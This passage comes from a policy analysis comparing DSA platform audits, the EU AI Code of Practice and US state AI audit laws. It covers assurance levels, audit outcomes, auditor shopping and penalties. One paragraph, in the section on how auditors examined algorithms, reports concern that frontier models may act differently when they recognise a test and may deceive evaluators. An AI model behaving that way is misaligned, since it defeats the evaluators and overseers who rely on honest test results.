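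The strict rule may tempt an auditor to be lenient about a borderline failure, because recording it as a comment instead of a negative conclusion changes the overall opinion, which the company is likely to care about. The regulation tries to prevent this by stating that comments should not concern whether the platform complied. A comment might suggest a stricter benchmark or better maintenance of a control, but an archive without dates is a breach and belongs in a negative conclusion.

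The rule doesn't work well when an auditor cannot reach a conclusion. If 39 conclusions are positive and the auditor has too little evidence for the fortieth, none of the three opinions fits, because the conclusions aren't all positive, none has comments and none is negative. The auditor then has to explain why it could not reach reasonable assurance. But if one of the 39 has a comment, the conditions for "positive with comments" are literally met, although the auditor still can't tell whether the platform complied with one of its obligations. The drafters can hardly have intended an insignificant comment to make that difference.

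### Test results and "substantial" compliance

An evaluator under the Code reports a measurement with a margin of error, not an opinion of this kind. If a model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks (30%), its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. If the provider's framework calls for stronger safeguards at 40%, the provider has to decide for itself whether this result requires them.

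The Code sets a standard for testing models. Tests must be accurate in their own setting, be informative about the model's behaviour outside it, and be repeatable by others. Testers must also try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the criminals they are worried about would. Repeating a test reduces random error, but if the testers gave the model poor tools, every repetition will underestimate its abilities.

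The Illinois audit ends with a statement on whether the company "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the law. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. The law does not require a separate verdict on each duty, and one failure does not determine the overall conclusion. If a developer kept 39 of 40 promises, a DSA-style rule would produce a negative opinion, while the Illinois auditor would probably find substantial compliance and describe the exception.

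A judgment about whether a developer substantially complied is arguably a more informative summary, but it gives the auditor much more discretion. Two auditors could disagree about whether a developer that skipped one of three required safety tests substantially complied, and the law has no rule to settle the matter. Readers also can't compare two developers' results unless the auditors interpreted "substantially complied" in the same way.

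Section 10 does not state a level of assurance. Its reference to auditing standards suggests reasonable assurance, because in American accountancy an audit provides reasonable assurance, while a review provides less. But those standards were written for company accounts, and a firm applying them to a safety framework would have to decide which parts fit. The state could remove the doubt by asking auditors to name the level of assurance in the report.

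### What the first 19 audit reports concluded

Zornetta's study of the first 19 audit reports found that 17 of the audits used ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work on matters other than company accounts. The reports on the other two, FTI Consulting's audit of X and the audit of Wikipedia by Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, did not clearly explain what standard the auditors used instead. Her counts of the conclusions on each service's obligations show a striking pattern when added up by auditor.

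| Auditor | Services | In compliance | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | 583 | 33 | 4 | 28 | 0 |
| Deloitte | 4 | 169 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 55 |
| KPMG | 3 | 162 | 38 | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| FTI Consulting | 1 | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Holistic AI | 1 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 1,063 | 93 | 39 | 53 | 57 |

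(Zornetta's text credits EY with nine audits, but the services she lists for it come to ten, which also brings the total to 19.)

The auditors found the platforms compliant in 81% of the 1,305 conclusions and noncompliant in 3%, and they reached no verdict in another 8%. Eight services had at least one failure, so under the audit regulation their overall opinions should have been negative. That group includes both Apple's App Store, with two failures, and Booking.com, with 17.

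Almost all the inconclusive results came from Deloitte, which audited Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn and Zalando. Booking.com accounts for 30 of them and Zalando for 18. EY and KPMG, across 13 services, reached a verdict on every obligation except those under investigation. Deloitte's clients may have kept poorer records, but it is more likely that Deloitte demanded more evidence before signing or had a different policy for missing evidence. A platform's results therefore seem to depend partly on which firm it hired, which a common level of assurance should prevent.

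Zornetta's figures don't support her conclusion that social media platforms did worse than other services. Of the 39 failures, 28 belong to marketplaces, app stores, search engines and Booking.com. The other 11 belong to social media, and nine of those are X's. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Pinterest had none. However, auditors more often left social media obligations undecided because of investigations, and some of those may be failures.

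The label "partly compliant" is also slightly misleading if it stands for "positive with comments", as seems likely, because a platform in that category has met the obligation under the regulation. The figures are also limited because auditors divided the law into different numbers of obligations. Zalando's report has conclusions on 87, and Bing's on 32.

Her criticism of the methods is better supported. Auditors mostly checked samples of individual decisions and documents, and paid less attention to whether the platform had reliable systems for producing them. Few compared a platform's transparency reports with the entries it had submitted to the Commission's public database of moderation decisions, an easy way to catch errors. Much of their evidence came from the platforms themselves. FTI Consulting judged that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data, although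 the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view.

Zornetta says it is effectively impossible to determine reasonable assurance without shared benchmarks. That is too strong for simple duties, such as publishing a report on time, but she is right about duties whose wording is open to interpretation. For example, an auditor can be 95% sure that a platform decides complaints within 72 hours without knowing whether 72 hours counts as timely.

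### How auditors examined algorithms

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how the auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled three sets of rules: the requirements to explain recommendations to users and give them control over what is recommended, the ban on profiling-based advertising to minors, and the ban on using sensitive data, such as health or religion, to target advertisements. The auditors used inconsistent methods for the same rule, and their work on AI-based systems lacked technical depth.

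Solarova and colleagues attribute this to the techniques that ISAE 3000 audits inherit from financial auditing: inspecting documents, watching a process, questioning staff, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure. These techniques establish that a control exists and works on the day of the check. That is adequate for an approval process in an accounts department, but a recommender system changes as it learns from users, so the result may soon be out of date.

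Relying on the platform's account of its own system also creates a circularity problem. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations of why users see a video, which found that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who reads the code that generates the explanations and sees that every video gets one could find the system compliant without noticing that some of them are false.

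The proposed remedy is algorithmic auditing, in which the auditor simulates users and records what the system shows them. For example, to check the rule on minors, an auditor could open several accounts registered to 15-year-olds, use some to watch football videos and others to watch make-up tutorials, and compare the advertisements. If the football accounts got more advertisements for boots, the platform would have to explain why. The audit regulation already allows simulated and live tests like these, so auditors could start without a change in the law.

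The method's results can change with the age of the accounts, the length of each session and the number of videos watched, so a platform could dispute an unwelcome finding by criticizing the set-up. Solarova and colleagues studied four platforms and two audit firms, which is too few to show that every auditor works this way. But auditors still need to observe what an algorithm does, because reading about it is a poor substitute.

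Frontier models make the problem harder, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A platform auditor has to worry that the company prepared a misleading test environment. An evaluator of a frontier model must also worry that the model will deceive them, and the Code tells evaluation teams to minimise this risk.

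### Levels of assurance for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale for how far readers can trust an audit of an AI developer. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which test AI models. Not all the co-authors endorsed every claim.

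The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly speak about a particular system. They recommend it as a starting point for every frontier developer.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
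- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** take still less on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it in any way that matters. Neither is feasible yet.

These levels measure something different from reasonable assurance. An auditor could be 95% confident in a sample of test records and still rely on the company's word that the records are complete. That reliance would lower the audit's AAL, however large the sample. AAL-4 would also be stronger than anything the DSA requires, since reasonable assurance allows for the possibility that a competent auditor misses deception.

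The first DSA audits look closer to AAL-1 than the auditors' access rights would suggest. The auditors had a legal right to see almost everything but mostly worked from the platforms' own material. An Illinois audit will cover the whole company's compliance, as AAL-2 would, but the law's access clause may not let the auditor verify the company's statements. These placements are rough because the scale was written for AI developers.

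Brundage and colleagues borrow from industries where companies already show secrets to outsiders, citing financial auditors, prospective buyers of a company, testers who try to break into computer systems, and laboratories that test consumer products. One borrowed method would let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive files on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The summary of their proposal includes no platform law among its models.

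They depart from both the DSA and the Illinois law on how long a conclusion lasts. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, an auditor might find in March that a model's safeguards work, assuming the model cannot browse the web. If the developer added browsing in May, the finding would expire at once. Under a yearly audit, customers could keep relying on it until the next report. Slow-moving matters such as governance would still get periodic reviews, and software would continuously monitor fast-changing ones.

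The scheme's continuous checks would need far more qualified people than a yearly audit does, and the profession is small. A company might also advertise an AAL-1 audit simply as "an independent audit". Still, publishing the level would let readers see how much the auditor took on trust, which they cannot tell from the three DSA verdicts.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have since given outsiders more access than any law requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access like that of its own employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners, officials who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

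OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

An assessor who works inside a company with an employee's access can come across evidence that an auditor with only a right to request documents might not know to ask for, such as a worried message from an engineer or a safety test that has disappeared from the schedule. OpenAI's agreed scopes may limit such discoveries, since an assessor who examines one subject has no reason to see the rest. Anthropic's arrangement with METR therefore looks closer to AAL-2, although it covers only one organisation.

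The assessors are somewhat less independent than bank examiners, who work for a regulator and cannot be sent home by the bank. No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to renew their agreements, so an assessor who wants to stay may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings. METR's right to publish without a veto reduces that risk, but a DSA auditor has a statutory right to the evidence and does not depend on the company's goodwill to see it.

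Arrangements that embed assessors in a company are audits only if the assessors judge the company against a stated standard and reach a conclusion. Otherwise, they could still supply much of the evidence for an audit. Under the Code, embedded assessors could also serve as independent external evaluators if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and remain free to reach their own conclusions.

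## Reports, follow-up and penalties

Only the DSA requires a company to answer its auditor's recommendations in writing. A developer in Illinois will have to publish the recommendations but not reply to them, and a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice has to tell the AI Office whether its evaluators' findings influenced the decision to release a model. The examiner cannot order the company to fix anything under any of these regimes. Pressure to do so comes from publicity and regulators, who can impose far larger fines in the EU than in the United States.

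### After a DSA audit

The platform sends the report to its national regulator and the Commission, then has three months to publish it, along with its risk assessment and its reply to the auditor. Under Article 42 of the DSA, the platform can cut passages that would reveal confidential information, weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. The regulators still get the full text and the platform's reasons for the cuts, so they can check whether it removed something only because it was embarrassing.

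Auditors use a template in the audit regulation to report their names, the outsiders they consulted and their test results. The individual auditors' names appear to be missing from the public copy of FTI Consulting's (2024) report on X. The Commission can therefore check whether any of them used to work for X, but readers can't.

A platform that rejects a recommendation must justify this in its reply, due within a month, and describe any other steps it has taken to address the breach. The law sets no standard for the justification.

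X's first reply shows how little this can achieve. FTI had found that X did not properly assess how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of its data risks, but never produced it. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the duties meant, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

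X then hired a different firm, BDO, for the second audit. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises its members to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is already investigating, and BDO did so. The change is the clearest sign of auditor shopping so far, because X replaced a critical auditor with one that it could expect to withhold conclusions. However, X was entitled to change auditors, and its motive is unknown. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

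*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that the auditor FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument but could only repeat its verdict.

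The next audit provides a modest check on the platform's reply. Auditors must examine whether the platform met its Article 37 duties in the previous audit, including the duty to reply. A missing reply could therefore lead to a negative conclusion a year later, but a weak one probably wouldn't, because the article requires only a justification.

### How the Commission has used audit reports

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It found that X's "verified" checkmark deceived users, that X's public advertising archive was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. FTI had given X a positive conclusion on the archive, and X used this in its defence.

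The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) rejects that defence. The audit exists to inform the Commission, which need not accept its outcome "at face-value". The Commission also rejected X's argument that it had not broken the rules intentionally or negligently because the audit report confirmed that they allowed different interpretations. It gave audits even less weight where, as in BDO's report, they contain no conclusion on the duties under investigation. An auditor that gives no conclusion to avoid contradicting the Commission therefore gives its client nothing to rely on.

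The Commission used facts from FTI's report against X. The DSA requires platforms to make the archive available through an API, which lets other software query it. FTI's auditors had received an error message when they tried the API, and had found the search results "overly challenging for the average user". The Commission considered the failed API test alone a sign of non-compliance, although FTI had passed X on the same obligation.

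Most of the evidence came from outside the audit. Commission staff tested X's advertisement archive and found that it made users wait 200 seconds for a report that the system could produce in 15. A researcher at the French institute ISC-PIF collected advertisements that 151 X users in France had seen, then looked for them in the archive. He found 52% of one sample (5,768 of 11,045) and 58% of a random sample of 250. An auditor with a legal right to X's data could have made the same comparison more easily.

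The decision also made an audit part of the remedy. X had 90 working days to submit an action plan for the archive and researchers' access, including an independent audit of whether it carried out the changes. X had to name the auditors and describe their methods, timing and follow-up. This audit should be easier than the yearly one because the auditor can check a list of specific changes, such as free API access for researchers. X still chooses the auditor, but the Commission learns the name in advance.

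eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* explains the next steps. The board of national regulators comments on the plan, and the Commission then sets a deadline. If X continues to break the rules, the Commission can add periodic penalties.

The DSA caps fines at 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to Albert, KPMG gave no opinion on AliExpress's risk assessment and mitigation in the company's first audit because the Commission was investigating it. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

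Meta may also face a penalty. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, describes millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It accuses Meta of assessing the risk poorly and leaving it largely unchanged over its first four yearly risk assessments. EY had reached no conclusion on the duties to assess and reduce risk in its first audits of either service. The findings are provisional, and Meta can still respond.

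### What the AI Office receives

The Code of Practice has no audit report. Its nearest equivalent is the Model Report, which the provider writes itself. The final text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider to include:

- all results of tests that are relevant to the model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test;
- the access and resources that it gave the outside evaluators;
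- the evaluators' own reports, if available;
- whether and how their input affected the decision to release the model.

The evaluators can instead describe their access directly to the AI Office, which is useful if they think the provider gave them too little. They also keep control over publishing their findings. But existing confidentiality obligations override the duty to attach their reports, so a strict contract could keep an evaluator's report from the AI Office. The provider would still have to disclose the test results in its own words.

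The AI Office gets the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. A provider acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The public gets at most a summary, and providers need not publish one for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

If outside testers find a dangerous ability, the Code is in one respect stricter than the DSA. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting, withholding or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again. A DSA platform can keep running after a negative audit opinion while it disputes it with its auditor. However, signatories to the Code judge for themselves whether the risks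 are acceptable, and they don't have to answer the evaluators' recommendations one by one.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider breaks the Act's rules, refuses access for an official evaluation, or gives incorrect information. Breaching the Code of Practice is not in itself grounds for a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

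### Reports and penalties in the American laws

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and give the Attorney General the full text on request. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

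Illinois's SB 315 gives a developer 30 days after receiving the report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. According to Latham & Watkins, the developer also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. Unlike their European counterparts, the officials who enforce the law start with the same redacted document as the public. They can probably obtain more during an investigation, since the legislature exempted auditors' work papers from public disclosure if the state acquires them.

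The Illinois auditor must describe each material deviation, explain the reasons for it and recommend improvements. The developer can therefore explain its deviations through the auditor, but it doesn't have to say what it will do about the recommendations. Only the Attorney General can sue under the law, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In the earlier example of the late biology tests, the developer has to publish the Illinois auditor's finding but can ignore the advice to let the biology team approve every release. If the tests are late again the next year, the auditor will report this again. The Attorney General could sue after the first report. Under the DSA, a platform in a similar position would have a month to accept the recommendation or reject it with reasons.

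In California and New York, nobody outside the company checks a developer's safety frameworks and model reports before it publishes them. Both states also require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Officials receive these reports after something has gone wrong, whereas an audit could reveal a broken promise before it causes harm.

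| Regime | Who gets the full report | What the public sees | Written reply to recommendations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA audit | The Commission and the national regulator | The report and the platform's reply, with cuts | Required within a month | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Code of Practice | The AI Office | At most a summary of the Model Report | Not required | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (AI Act) |
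| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The Attorney General, on request | A redacted report | Not required | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Nobody automatically | A summary and a redacted report | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California (SB 53) | No audit | Frameworks and model reports | No audit | $1 million |
| New York (RAISE Act) | No audit | Frameworks and model reports | No audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

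The American penalties are small for large developers. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of up to $1.2 billion under the DSA and $600 million under the AI Act. The highest Illinois penalty, $3 million, would be 0.015% of its revenue. The Attorney General might count several violations separately, but it would take 200 at the highest rate to match the maximum AI Act fine. A large developer is more likely to worry about customers, investors and insurers reading the audit report than about the penalty.

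OpenAI will soon be able to compare the systems first-hand. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so the special duties begin around December 2026. OpenAI should receive its first DSA audit report, covering only ChatGPT, shortly before the Illinois audit duty starts in January 2028.

### Whether publication makes auditors cautious

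One argument against publishing audit reports is that auditors would write more frankly if only the company and the regulator read them, because a company that fears lawsuits would have less reason to dispute private criticism.

The first DSA audit reports were vague. Albert points to the rule that platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do these assessments. But they did not say that any particular feature should have been assessed, a judgment that would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

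Albert attributes auditors' caution to the lack of benchmarks and to their fear of legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Publication is probably not the main cause, since both problems would remain if the reports were secret and only the Commission read them. The company would also still choose the next year's auditor. FTI wrote critical reports on X and Pornhub knowing that both would become public.

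Secrecy would also have hidden weaknesses in the audits. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* used the reports to compare how auditors checked the rules on influencers' advertising at eight platforms. All eight passed, although the auditors understood the obligation differently and applied different levels of rigour. Few people will read reports this long, so Scott and Jahangir's publication, Tech Policy Press, built a library that lets an AI assistant search them and cite the page.

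Published results also show trends, though these can be hard to interpret. KPMG (2026) found that negative conclusions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG audits platforms itself, and its first-round figures are less favourable to platforms than Zornetta's, presumably because the two counted differently. Platforms may have improved, or auditors may have become more lenient. X's change of auditor explains only part of the fall in negative conclusions, since FTI's nine negative conclusions on X were less than a quarter of the 39 that Zornetta counted in the first round.

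The DSA's approach of a full report for regulators and a redacted one for the public is the best available compromise. Illinois could adopt it by requiring that the unredacted report go to the Attorney General, and could also require developers to reply to each recommendation. Replying would be a small burden. X's example suggests that this duty would not force an unwilling company to change, but it would put the company's reasons on record for the Attorney General and the next auditor to use.

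### The auditor's own liability

The Commission can fine a platform for breaching the DSA, but not its auditor. When the Commission contradicted FTI's positive conclusion on X's archive, it fined only X. An auditor's main risks are a claim from its client, discipline by its profession and damage to its reputation. Albert notes that the British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. Audit firms say they are cautious because they fear liability, and that fear has some basis, but no auditor has yet faced consequences simply for disagreeing with the Commission about X.

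SB 1047 would have made it illegal for an auditor to knowingly make a material misrepresentation in a report, with a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones. Latham & Watkins describes neither a similar rule nor immunity for auditors in Illinois. Punishing only deliberate falsehoods is sensible, because auditors who could be punished for honest mistakes would have a reason to avoid reaching conclusions.

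The DSA does not protect an auditor from losing a client it has criticised, as FTI lost X as a client. The Code gives better protection to outside researchers who study a model after its release. A signatory may not retaliate legally or technically against researchers who test the model and publish in good faith, as long as they don't disrupt the service, misuse sensitive data or endanger the public. The signatory must normally let them publish within 30 business days.
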